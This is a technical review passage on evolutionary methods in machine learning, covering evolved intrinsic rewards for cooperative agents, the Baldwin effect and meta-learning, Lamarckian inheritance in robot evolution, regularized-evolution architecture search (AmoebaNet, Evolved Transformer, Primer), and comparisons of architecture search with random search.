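Evolutionary theory predicts the result in the second row. An agent whose reward encourages cleaning helps everyone, but it spends time away from the apples while selfish players eat them. Selection by individual score then removes that reward, even though the group would do better if everyone had it.

Grouping similar agents lets cooperators benefit from one another's work. The grouping had no effect without a reward network. It also requires a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which the researchers took directly from the game.

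The shared network did not need such a measure. For each game, the system drew one reward network from a separate population and gave it to all five players. For selection, the system scored each player's policy by that player's own earnings and the reward network by the group's total. The players therefore had identical internal rewards, and those rewards were selected for group success. The experiment does not show which of these two changes mattered more, or whether either would have been enough alone.

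The evolved rewards also differed between games. Wang and colleagues interpret the final network in Cleanup as simply rewarding agents for other players' success. In Harvest, two important weights grew large with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed a reason to stop others from taking too many apples. All these agents knew exactly what the others earned, which members of real groups usually don't.

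### When internal reward and winning come apart

None of these experiments measured whether agents kept pursuing their evolved rewards after those rewards stopped serving the outer objective, which is the most important question for comparisons with human evolution. In Capture the Flag, a test could put trained agents in a game where tagging still earned internal reward but no longer helped the team. Jaderberg and colleagues report no such test. They changed the maps, teammates and opponents, but capturing flags was still both the way to win and a source of internal reward.

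If the inner loop kept training in such a game without further selection, it would push the policy towards internal reward even if the team began to lose, because the inner objective does not include winning. An agent's behaviour after training stopped is harder to predict. It might keep tagging out of habit, even if tagging no longer earned internal reward. Researchers could check for this by moving the internal reward to a different action and seeing whether the agent switched to that action.

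The nearest evidence comes from the grid experiments of Singh and colleagues, where agents with an excessive reward for relief from thirst drank at the expense of eating. Some agents in the box experiment likewise kept both boxes open but took too little time to eat. These agents followed rewards that did not match fitness, but the search rejected those rewards, so the results are weak evidence about the rewards that selection would keep. A better test would select rewards in one set of environments and then move the agents to another, where following the same rewards lowered their fitness. The equivalent test for the cooperative agents would be to place them in a group of selfish strangers, which Wang and colleagues did not report trying.

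## Selection on a learner's starting point: the Baldwin effect

Evolved rewards shape what an agent learns to do. Evolution can also change how easily the agent learns it, even under Baldwinian inheritance, where nothing learned passes to the next generation. Because selection comes after learning, it favours starting points from which good behaviour is easy to learn. After many generations, a population may need little or no learning to do something its ancestors learned slowly. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

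In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney separates two parts of the Baldwin effect. Learning lets an organism make up for flaws in its genes, so organisms with nearly right genotypes survive and reproduce. But learning also takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so in a stable environment selection favours organisms that need less of it.

### Turning a needle in a haystack into a slope

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built the first computer model of the effect. Their organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) connection patterns is useful. The rest are equally useless, so a nearly correct pattern gives no hint that the answer is close. Each connection has its own gene, which can be right, wrong or learnable.

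The first generation has 1,000 organisms. Each of their genes is right with probability 0.25, wrong with probability 0.25 and learnable with probability 0.5. During its life, an organism makes up to 1,000 guesses, each of which sets all its learnable connections at random, and it stops if it finds the right pattern. If it succeeds on guess i, its fitness is

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000.

An organism born with every gene right needs no guesses and scores 20. One that succeeds on guess 200 scores 16.2. An organism that never succeeds, including any with a wrong gene, scores 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. A child takes its genes up to a random point from one parent and the rest from the other, with no mutation. Learnable genes stay learnable in the child, whatever the parents guessed.

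Now take an organism with q learnable genes and no wrong ones. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^q, so success takes 2^q guesses on average. Each gene that changes from learnable to right halves the search. For small q, expected fitness is close to 20 − 0.019 × 2^q. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the values with the limit of 1,000 guesses included:

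| Learnable genes, the rest right | Chance that one guess succeeds | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guess needed | 20.0 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.0 |

Without learning, every row but the first would have a fitness of 1. Learning makes fitness rise as the number of learnable genes falls from about 15 to five, so selection can act on each step.

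Some organisms have to start on the slope. Only about three in 1,000 have no wrong genes (0.75²⁰ = 0.0032), and not all of those guess the answer in time. In *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, Belew (1990) estimated that about two of the first 1,000 would succeed, and reported that simulations agreed. However, the estimate assumes that each organism has ten learnable genes. Organisms with no wrong genes have 13 learnable genes on average, and summing over all possible numbers of learnable genes gives about 0.6 successes, so the first success may take a few generations. After that, change is rapid. In a similar simulation in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the wrong genes had disappeared by about generation 20.

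The model also assumes that an organism can recognize the right pattern when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can occur. An innate trait may therefore have begun as a goal that an organism's ancestors pursued by learning.

### Why some genes stay learnable

The table also shows why some genes stay learnable. An organism with one learnable gene has an expected fitness of 19.96, only 0.2% below the 20 of an organism with every gene set correctly. Hinton and Nowlan attributed the many genes that stayed learnable in their simulation to this weak selection. In their plot, the share of learnable genes seemed to level off at about 45%.

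Harvey found that chance also plays a large part. The first very successful organism leaves so many descendants that half or more of the gene pool typically comes from it within ten generations, which spreads its mixture of right and learnable genes. Random variation in the number of offspring, known as genetic drift, then eliminates one version or the other at each position. If the learnable version takes over at a position, only mutation can reverse this. After 500 generations, 19 of Harvey's 20 runs had at least one such position, and between 6% and 20% of all genes were still learnable. He could not reproduce the 45%, and suggested that it might come from a programming quirk or a loosely hand-drawn graph.

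### How well evolution does without learning

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved their problem. They also argued that it could not have kept a solution, because a perfect organism would usually have imperfect children, but *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this argument is wrong.

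Suppose a perfect organism provides the first part of a child's genes, and a random mate, with half its genes right, provides the rest. The child is perfect only if every gene from the mate is right. The chance of this is 1/2 if the mate provides one gene, 1/4 if it provides two, and so on, and the average over the 19 possible crossover points is about 1/19. In a large population, the perfect organism's fitness of 20 gives it about 20 matings in which it provides the first part, and so slightly more than one perfect child. It also has about 20 matings in which it provides the second part, so the expected total is about two perfect children, and perfect organisms multiply quickly once one appears.

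Fontanari and Santos (2017) raised a different objection in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*. The original plot and its many replications showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. In the complete Baldwin effect, the inborn answer replaces learning throughout the population. They ran the simulation until this happened or became impossible, and found that learning helped greatly. The table compares their results with those of the earlier test without learning. All three populations have 1,000 organisms.

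| Genes at the start | Guesses allowed | Chance that the inborn answer takes over | Average generations when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% right, 25% wrong, 50% learnable | 1,000 | 16.7% | 2,026 |
| 25% right, 25% wrong, 50% learnable | 1, so no benefit from learning | About 1 in 10 million (extrapolated) | Not estimated |
| 50% right, 50% wrong | None | 17.2% | 174 |

The measured benefit of learning depends almost entirely on the choice of control. In the second row, the learnable genes are useless, so three-quarters of all genes are initially no help. In the third row, equal numbers of right and wrong genes replace the learnable ones. The third row seems the fairer control, because a connection that can't be learned still has to be set one way or the other. Compared with that control, learning does not make the inborn answer any more likely, and the answer takes over ten times as long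 to spread. Learning does provide early success. A typical learning population soon succeeds through a mixture of inborn settings and guesses, while a population without learning gains nothing until a perfect organism appears, and usually loses some of the necessary genes first.

Hinton and Nowlan also claimed that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as a whole new organism. Santos and colleagues estimated that it takes about ten trials to match one organism. Learning could still be more efficient, since a trial usually uses far fewer resources than an organism's whole life.

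Very easy learning can even hinder the evolution of an inborn answer. With 20 genes, the inborn answer was most likely to take over when organisms were limited to about 250 guesses, because a higher limit makes a few learnable genes almost harmless. When Fontanari and Santos let the limit itself evolve, it rose well above 250. The fitness formula directly rewards a higher limit, since success on guess 200 scores 16.2 with a limit of 1,000 but 18.1 with a limit of 2,000. Selection among individuals therefore worked against the replacement of learning by instinct.

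All of this concerns an extreme landscape with a single spike. Hinton and Nowlan said the effect would be of little interest to biologists who think natural landscapes already have gentle slopes.

### Evolving a starting point for gradient descent

Fernando and colleagues responded to these doubts by changing the problem. In the 1987 model, the right answer never changes, so evolution could in principle find it without learning. They gave their networks a range of tasks that no fixed behaviour could handle, and evolved starting weights from which gradient descent could learn each task quickly. This use of the Baldwin effect is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

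They compared it with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), the method with gradients at both levels, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. MAML also searches for good starting weights θ. For task i, with loss Lᵢ, the inner loop takes a step of size α:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

The outer loop then adjusts θ to reduce Lᵢ(θᵢ′), the loss after learning, averaged over many tasks and measured on fresh examples. Because θᵢ′ itself depends on θ, the gradient for the outer loop is

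(I − αHᵢ)∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′),

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of Lᵢ at θ. Every extra inner step adds another factor like the one in brackets, which is why MAML cannot handle long inner loops.

In the first task, a network saw ten points from a sine wave and had to predict ten others. The waves varied in phase and had amplitudes from 0.1 to 5, and the network had five gradient descent steps to fit each one. Fernando and colleagues evolved the starting weights with a genetic algorithm and, separately, with an evolution strategy. Both methods achieved errors comparable to MAML's, and their networks adapted faster than one pretrained on sine waves in the ordinary way. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that MAML was more data-efficient. It also trained far fewer networks, since each generation of the genetic algorithm trained 100 candidates on the same 25 waves.

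The evolved network already produced a sine wave before any learning, but its faster adaptation is better evidence that it had evolved a readiness to learn. Even a network that could not learn would evolve towards a sine wave, because the average of all the waves in the task is itself a sine wave, with an amplitude of about 1.6. Exposure to many sine waves does not explain the faster adaptation, because the pretrained network had also seen many and was slower to fit a new one.

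The other tasks involved a simulated cheetah that learned to run by reinforcement learning. Evolution set its starting weights, learning rate and two other hyperparameters. It also set the cheetah's 12 possible actions, each a combination of seven motor torques. In one task, the cheetah had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes, and each episode lasted 30 simulated seconds, enough for 75 gradient updates. Fitness was the total reward over ten episodes, including the reward earned while still learning, which favoured fast learners.

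The best agents started every episode from the same inherited weights and learned to run in whichever direction earned reward. Learning rates evolved to high values, between 0.005 and 0.01, whereas in the 1987 model selection can gradually remove learning. The discount factor fell to 0.92, the lowest value allowed, so the agents gave most weight to the next dozen or so steps. Evolution fixed biases that made learning fast, such as the available actions and the initial behaviour. A fully innate way of running could not have scored well, because it would have been wrong in half the episodes.

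Fernando and colleagues also used evolution to choose which weights could change during learning, imitating Hinton and Nowlan's learnable genes. This improved neither learning speed nor final performance.

### Bodies that learn faster

A learner's starting point can also be its body. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated creatures made of a head and jointed limbs. Mutations added or removed limbs and changed their length, density and joints. Each new creature learned to control its body from scratch over 5 million steps of experience, and its fitness was its average reward at the end. A typical run trained 4,000 bodies over about ten generations.

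Later bodies learned faster than their ancestors, although fitness did not measure speed of learning. The preprint *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) suggests that stable, energy-efficient bodies are easier to control, which improves both early progress and final performance. Selection for final performance would then also favor faster learning. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. The fixed training budget may also contribute, because a creature that learns slowly may not have finished learning after 5 million steps.

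The benefit extended to new tasks. Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each of three environments and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks. Bodies from the hardest environment, where creatures had to push a box across rough ground, did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The differences were clearer when training was only a fifth as long. Since every controller started from scratch, the advantage must have come from the bodies.

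### Passing on learned weights, or discarding them

Whether offspring do better with their parents' learned weights depends on how similar their tasks are. In the forwards-and-backwards task, the Lamarckian cheetahs learned only to run backwards and scored worse than agents that never learned. In a second task, the cheetah had to match a target speed that rose slightly with each episode. The Lamarckian agents did best on this task because weights trained for one speed were a good start for the next, and the Baldwinian agents came second.

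However, the comparison changed two things. Lamarckian agents kept their weights between episodes as well as passing them on, while Baldwinian agents reset theirs every episode. The failure to run forwards may be due as much to the missing resets as to inheritance. Fernando and colleagues also ran the direction task only five times, twice with each kind of inheritance and once without learning. Still, the evolved settings fit the explanation. Lamarckian learning rates fell to 0.00001, a thousandth of the highest Baldwinian values, so those agents barely learned during their lives.

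Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, made a cleaner comparison between two systems, with 20 runs of each. They evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated robots that had to visit a series of points. Every robot had 280 learning trials after birth, and the systems differed only in whether children inherited learned controller weights. (Luo and colleagues call the system without this inheritance Darwinian, but it is Baldwinian in the sense used here.) After 30 generations, fitness was about 25% higher in the Lamarckian system. It had matched the other system's final fitness in half as many generations.

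Lamarckian robots performed better at birth, but they also gained more from learning. Selection can therefore favour easy learning even when offspring inherit what their parents learned. However, variety among the robots' bodies fell faster. This did no harm on a task that never changed, but Luo and colleagues warn that it could leave a population unable to adapt to a new one. Earlier studies in their review had found much the same trade-off between quick progress and the risk of getting stuck.

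### When selection favours learning

A simple calculation connects these results. Suppose success at a task is worth B, learning it costs c, and a particular inborn answer works in a fraction p of the tasks an organism may face. On average, the learner gets B − c and the organism with the inborn answer gets pB. Selection favours the learner if

c < (1 − p)B.

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, p is 1 for the right answer, so learning can never do better. But once only a few genes are left to learn, c is so small that those genes can stay learnable by chance. In the cheetah's direction task, p is about 1/2, and selection favors learning unless it uses up half the reward. Varied tasks lower p, as does an environment that changes faster than genes can adapt. In a related case, AutoML-Zero, evolution writes the learning program, and learning appears only when the search uses many tasks.

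Selection can also reduce c without making any one answer inborn, as it did for the cheetahs. Wang gives the example of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The tendency to form them is innate, but the animal has to learn the layout of each new place.

Evolution improves a learner's starting point only if learning is hard enough for a good start to matter, but not so hard that almost no learners succeed. Fernando and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which Keesing and Stork evolved the starting weights of networks that recognized handwritten digits. Networks given too much training did well from any starting weights, while too little training did not smooth the fitness landscape enough. Evolution was significantly faster when the amount of training varied at random, because there were then always some networks that got little training.

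Learning also takes computation. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, robots that learned took eight generations to reach speeds that took 21 generations without learning, but they needed many more evaluations.

Selection can favour faster improvement even if it brings no immediate benefit, provided several lineages survive long enough. Frans (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, tested this with genomes of two numbers. The first was the genome's fitness, and the second controlled how far the first could change per mutation. Genomes did not learn within a lifetime, so they improved only through mutation over generations. In a large, varied population, the second number rose steadily, since lineages that took larger steps eventually produced the fittest descendants. When only the single best genome survived each generation,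 the second number showed no clear trend.

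## Regularized evolution of network architectures

Architecture search automates the design of a network's layers and the connections between them. In 2017, Real and colleagues ran an evolutionary search for image classifiers five times, and the best network reached 94.6% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. A version of the search without selection reached 87.3%. The best hand-designed networks were still more accurate, and one of them, DenseNet, reached 96.7%. The populations tended to stop improving at different accuracies, some clearly below the best.

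In their 2018 work on regularized evolution, Real and colleagues used a more restricted search space, trained every child from scratch, and changed the rule for deleting networks.

### A search space of two small cells

The search space came from an earlier project, NASNet, which had explored it with reinforcement learning. It fixes the network's overall plan and leaves open only the contents of two kinds of small module, called cells. Normal cells preserve the size of the image, and reduction cells shrink it. The normal cells form three stacks of N cells each. All normal cells share one design and all reduction cells share another, so the search has to find only two designs, however deep the network is.

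A cell takes the outputs of the two previous cells as its inputs. It then repeats these steps five times:

1. Choose two of the results available so far, possibly the same one twice.
2. Apply an operation to each. There are eight operations, including convolutions (which slide a small filter across the image), pooling (which merges neighbouring values) and one that does nothing.
3. Add the two outcomes to make a new result, which later rounds can use.

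At the end, the cell joins all the unused results together as its output.

In round k, each half of the pair applies one of eight operations to one of k + 1 results. The number of ways to fill one cell is therefore the product of [8(k + 1)]² for k from 1 to 5, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, and the number for two cells is about 3 × 10²⁹. Many of these describe the same network, because the order within a pair makes no difference, but a search can still try only a tiny fraction of them.

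A mutation changes one half of one pair in one cell. It either connects that half to a different result, without creating a loop, or replaces its operation with a random one from the list. In 5% of cases, the child keeps its parent's architecture.

### One search, step by step

The population starts as 100 random architectures. In each cycle, the algorithm draws 25 members at random and picks the one with the highest validation accuracy as the parent. It mutates a copy of the parent and trains this child from random weights for 25 epochs on the CIFAR-10 training images. It then adds the child to the population and removes the oldest member.

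These networks were small, with N set to 3. Even so, a search through 20,000 models took about seven days on 450 graphics processors, or nearly four processor-hours per model. Real and colleagues then enlarged the 20 best models from each search by hand, adding more cells and more filters, and trained them for 600 passes. The search therefore used the accuracy of a small, briefly trained network as a proxy for that of a larger, fully trained one.

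### Why the oldest model dies

Training involves chance, so the same architecture gets a slightly different accuracy each time it trains. Ordinary tournament selection removes the worst model in each sample, so a model that once scored well by luck can survive for the whole search. With these settings, each member has a 22% chance of being in the sample (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22), and the member with the top score becomes the parent whenever it is sampled. A model that got the top score by luck would therefore produce about 22% of new models until another model scored higher.

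Under aging evolution, the same leader is removed after 100 cycles, leaving about 22 children. Its architecture can survive only through them, and each child is trained from scratch and scored separately. An architecture therefore lasts only if it repeatedly trains well, and one lucky run cannot keep it in the population for long. Real and colleagues call this regularization, a general term for measures that keep a method from fitting noise. The argument applies better to families of similar architectures than to single ones, because mutation is skipped only 5% of the time, so only about one of the 22 children would be an exact copy.

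To check whether aging helps with noise, Real and colleagues built a toy problem whose only difficulty is noise. A candidate is a string of D bits, and its score is the fraction of zeros plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, about the same as for their neural networks. If D is 100, changing a one to a zero raises the true score by 0.01, which is no larger than the typical error. They gave each search 10,000 evaluations and tuned aging and ordinary selection separately for each D. The two did equally well on short strings, but aging did significantly better on long ones.

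This makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it for neural networks. In the toy problem, each bit contributes independently and there are no local optima, whereas the parts of an architecture interact. Aging also both forces architectures to be retrained and preserves variety by limiting how long any model can dominate. Retraining and rescoring old models under ordinary selection would help separate these effects.

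The evidence that aging helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. In small experiments, Real and colleagues compared evolution with and without aging on five combinations of search space and dataset, and aging gave significantly higher accuracy on four. The exception was a greyscale version of ImageNet, on which the runs were extremely short. At full scale, they compared only one run with aging against two without it, which is too few to conclude much.

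### AmoebaNet and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Real and colleagues ran five full searches each with evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, using the same code to build and train the networks. In reinforcement learning, a second neural network wrote out each architecture piece by piece and received a reward based on the resulting accuracy. The comparison was reasonably fair to reinforcement learning, since Real and colleagues started from settings its developers had already tuned, then tried eight further learning rates. For evolution, they tried five combinations of population size and sample size.

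Evolution improved fastest, reaching half of its final accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning needed. By 20,000 models, the two had similar accuracy, and both were ahead of random search. The early lead mattered mainly to people who could not run the search for the full week.

The evolved architecture with the highest validation accuracy became AmoebaNet-A. With 3.2 million weights, it had a test error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for NASNet-A, the best design from the earlier reinforcement learning project, at 3.3 million. Real and colleagues also retrained the design on ImageNet at two larger sizes:

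| Network | Origin of the design | Weights | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Path-Net-131 | By hand | 79.5 million | 81.5% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 88.9 million | 82.7% |
| PNASNet-5 | Another automated search | 86.1 million | 82.9% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 86.7 million | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | Evolution | 469 million | 83.9% |

AmoebaNet-A was the first evolved classifier to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet, and its 83.9% accuracy was a record in 2018. However, at similar sizes the three automated designs were almost equally accurate, and the record came from making AmoebaNet-A more than five times larger.

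Real and colleagues created AmoebaNet-D by identifying which mutations were still raising fitness late in a search experiment and manually applying more mutations like them. AmoebaNet-D won a competition for the lowest cost of training an ImageNet classifier to a set accuracy, at $49.30.

### Selection for speed without a reward for speed

Once enlarged, the evolved networks needed less computation than networks found by reinforcement learning with similar accuracy. Efficiency did not count toward fitness, which was each model's accuracy after 25 training passes, however long those took. Real and colleagues speculated that the search had still selected for speed, because the processors worked independently and a model that trained quickly could reproduce sooner. In a week, a lineage of models that train in two hours can go through 84 generations, compared with 42 for models that take four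 hours.

The paper's results don't settle whether evolution favoured networks that train quickly. The evolved networks used about as much computation as those from random search, where nothing reproduces and quick training brings no advantage. The gap between evolution and reinforcement learning could therefore mean that reinforcement learning drifted towards networks that need more computation. But the evolved networks were also more accurate than the random ones, and greater accuracy often requires more computation, so some pressure towards speed may have kept their computation down.

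Researchers on evolutionary algorithms have studied the general effect as evaluation-time bias. *Asynchronous Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* links it to parsimony pressure, a push towards smaller solutions. In *Evaluation Time Bias in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*, Karns and Desell (2025) repeated simulations from Scott and De Jong (2015). They used ten simulated processors, a population of ten and a search space with two equally good solutions. When both regions took equally long to evaluate, the search ended at each solution about equally often. When one region was slower, the search favoured the faster one. The bias can begin before any selection, because the first random candidates to finish fill the initial population.

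Scott and De Jong found no bias when all candidates had the same fitness. This is probably because every candidate eventually finishes, so slow ones join the population later but just as often. A head start matters when selection is already spreading a lineage, because the advantage then compounds. *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs* (2023) reports earlier findings that the bias also depends on the spread of evaluation times and the number of processors. The AmoebaNet search used 450 processors and a population of 100, which is far from the conditions in these simulations.

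Singh, Lyu and Desell (2026), in *Repopulation Frequency as a Driving Factor in Bias Correction*, tested two remedies for evaluation-time bias by evolving small networks to forecast readings from aircraft, a coal power plant and wind turbines. One remedy chose parents that had reproduced least often, and the other let networks reproduce while they were still training. Alone or together, the remedies did not significantly improve the forecasts. Periodically replacing the worst of ten sub-populations with mutated copies of the best network helped more. On the power plant data, doing this after every 50 evaluations cut the error by 23%, while the average number of connections rose from 59 to over 130. The original search had evidently settled on networks that were too small, but the failure of the two remedies suggests that evaluation-time bias was not the main reason.

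These networks also inherited trained weights, unlike AmoebaNet, so the results do not settle the 2018 speculation. A direct test would be to repeat the AmoebaNet search, starting each generation only after every network in the previous one has finished training, and measure whether the winning networks need more compute.

### Starting from the Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) applied tournament selection, without aging, to the Transformer, the architecture that later became standard for large language models. The search space held about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ designs, so the researchers filled the first population with copies of the Transformer. They failed to find a proxy task that needed less compute and still predicted performance on English-to-German translation. Fully training one candidate on the translation task took about ten hours on one Google TPU chip.

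To save time, they eliminated weak candidates early, using a method they named progressive dynamic hurdles. In the main search it worked as follows:

1. The first 5,000 children each train for 60,000 steps. The average fitness of the population then becomes the first hurdle.
2. Later children also train for 60,000 steps, but those above the hurdle get another 60,000.
3. After 5,000 more children, the average fitness of the longest-trained members becomes a second hurdle. Children that clear both get a further 120,000 steps.

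More than 13,000 of the 15,000 children stopped after the first 60,000 steps. The search used 979 million training steps, whereas training every child for the maximum time would have taken 3.6 billion. However, the search may discard a design that starts slowly but would have finished well, much as population-based training discards high learning rates too soon.

In smaller trials, So and colleagues tested the hurdles and the starting population separately. They gave all searches about the same amount of computation and fully retrained the best model from each. The table shows averages over three searches. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

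| Starting population | Training steps per candidate | Candidates | Perplexity of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 30,000 to 180,000, with hurdles | 6,000 | 4.50 |
| Random designs | 30,000 to 180,000, with hurdles | 6,000 | 5.23 |
| Transformer | 30,000 | 14,857 | 4.53 |
| Transformer | 180,000 | 2,477 | 4.58 |
| Transformer | 300,000 | 1,486 | 4.61 |

The starting population mattered far more than the hurdles. Searches that began with random designs ended with architectures worse than the unmodified Transformer, which scored 4.75. Compared with a fixed 30,000 steps, the hurdles made little difference to the average score but gave much more consistent results.

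The Evolved Transformer kept much of the structure of the Transformer it evolved from. The upper parts of its encoder and decoder were almost identical to the Transformer's, and most of the changes were in the lower parts, where the search added branches and wide convolutions. With about 7 million weights, it scored 22.0 BLEU compared with the Transformer's 21.3, but the gain was only 0.2 with over 200 million weights.

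### Training cost as fitness

Two years later, the search in *Primer* (So et al., 2021) was designed to favor efficient training. It gave every candidate a fixed amount of computing time and used perplexity at the end as the measure of fitness. A change that doubled the time per step could therefore still be an improvement if the network learned three times as much from each example. Slower networks got fewer training steps, so the researchers did not need to decide how much accuracy a given saving was worth.

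The genotype was a program made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. A program had to use these operations to build attention, the Transformer's way of combining information from different words. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search by So and colleagues again started from copies of the Transformer, and this time it also used aging.

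The goal of the search was the best performance after 24 hours of training on a TPU chip, but the researchers scored candidates after at most seven hours and set hurdles that they expected about half to fail. The average candidate therefore needed 1.1 hours of training. The search covered about 25,000 candidates, and the researchers retrained the best 100 to choose the winner.

Most of Primer's advantage came from two changes. The first squares the output of ReLU, a function in the Transformer that replaces negative intermediate values with zero. The second mixes information from neighbouring words into the inputs to attention. Both changes slow each training step, but they reduce the number of steps needed by much more. At 537 million weights, Primer matched an older Transformer's perplexity with 4.2 times less computation, and an improved Transformer's perplexity with half the computation.

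The winning program also contained one change that generally hurt performance and others that did nothing useful, such as multiplying some values by −1.12. Selection acted on whole programs, so a useless change could spread along with a good one. The researchers had to remove changes one at a time to find out which mattered.

### Recent uses of evolution

Researchers still use evolution to design small models. *A Transformer-based Neural Architecture Search Method* (2025) searches over Transformers for translation, including different ways of calculating attention. It scores each candidate on more than one measure, so the search produces a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without losing on another. The forecasting networks of Singh and colleagues take even less compute to train. Across all their experiments, the search budgets allowed for 7.2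 million network evaluations.

Training every candidate in full is impractical for language models of useful size. The whole Primer search took roughly 27,000 chip-hours. To test the winning architecture at 1.9 billion parameters, So and colleagues trained a single model for about 72,000 chip-hours on much newer chips, and even that model was small compared with the leading language models of the time. A search for a large model's architecture therefore has to judge candidates by smaller or briefly trained versions, or reuse existing trained weights.

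## Architecture search compared with random search

A searched architecture can score well because the search was good, because its designers chose a good search space, or because they trained the final network with a better recipe. If nearly every network in the search space performs well, so will a random one. The proper control is to draw random architectures from the same search space, train them with the same recipe, use the same total computation and repeat everything with several seeds. The 2018 comparison in which regularized evolution beat random search came close to this standard. Many later methods that needed less computation did not, and in 2019 several groups reran them against better controls.

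The controls differed in whether they selected among candidates. Random search scores many random candidates and keeps the best. Random sampling takes one random candidate per seed, so its average result is the average quality of the search space. A search method should at least beat that average.

### Random search with an equal budget

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computation as DARTS, a leading method that chooses architectures by gradient descent. They used the DARTS search spaces for CIFAR-10 and for Penn Treebank (PTB), a small text dataset for testing language models. Earlier papers had made random search look weak by trying very few random architectures. The DARTS paper tried eight on PTB and 24 on CIFAR-10, and the paper on ENAS, a method based on reinforcement learning, tried one.

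Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search. The first stops training weak candidates early. All candidates train for one pass through the data, the best quarter train for four times as long, and this repeats up to a limit of 300 passes. A CIFAR-10 candidate took 19 minutes on average, compared with four hours for full training, so the search covered over 700 candidates in nine GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor).

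The second version uses weight sharing, which ENAS had introduced to cut the computation for a search from thousands of GPU-days to about one. One large network contains every operation in the search space, and each candidate is a path through it. For every batch of training examples, the program picks a random candidate and updates only the weights on its path. Afterwards it scores thousands of random candidates with these shared weights, without training any of them separately. Li and Talwalkar did this four times, retrained the top-scoring candidate of each run from scratch and kept the best of the four.

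| Method | PTB perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Most of the CIFAR-10 figures are averages over repeated training of one architecture, but the ENAS figure is a best result. With a fair budget and early stopping, DARTS's lead over random search fell from 3.5 points of perplexity to 0.5, and halved on CIFAR-10. Random search with weight sharing beat DARTS on PTB, but a second run with new seeds reached a perplexity of only 56.5. Six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% error, so DARTS probably kept a small advantage on images.

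Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018. Six came with code for the search, but none came with the random seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of them exactly. They could not reach the published ENAS perplexity of 56.3 even with the final architecture and code its developers had released. The same architecture scored 58.6 when the DARTS team trained it with their own code. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, predicted that readers who opened five recent papers at random would find most of the common mistakes.

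### How much comes from the training recipe

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight neural architecture search (NAS) methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times and drew eight random architectures from the same search space, then trained all 16 with the method's own recipe. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures did worse on average than the random ones. Only one method beat random sampling on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain over random sampling was 0.69 percentage points.

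One of the eight methods, NSGA-Net, is a genetic algorithm. It did slightly worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10 but better on the other four datasets, and on two of them it had the largest gain of any method. The methods' developers had mostly tuned them on CIFAR-10, so the results on other datasets may be the better test. With eight runs per method, though, the ranking is uncertain.

The training recipe made a much bigger difference. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with ten recipes. The plainest recipe trained the network for 600 passes over the data. The fullest trained it for 1,500 passes and, among other changes, hid patches of the images, switched off random paths in the network and widened its layers. Accuracy differed by more than three points between the two. The best random architecture under the fullest recipe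 reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with its usual training recipe. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and even the worst network reached 96.18%. The published result for DARTS, 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above this average. Replacing the set of operations with a deliberately poor one lowered the average by just 0.18 points. They concluded that accuracy depends mostly on the hand-designed layout around the operations.

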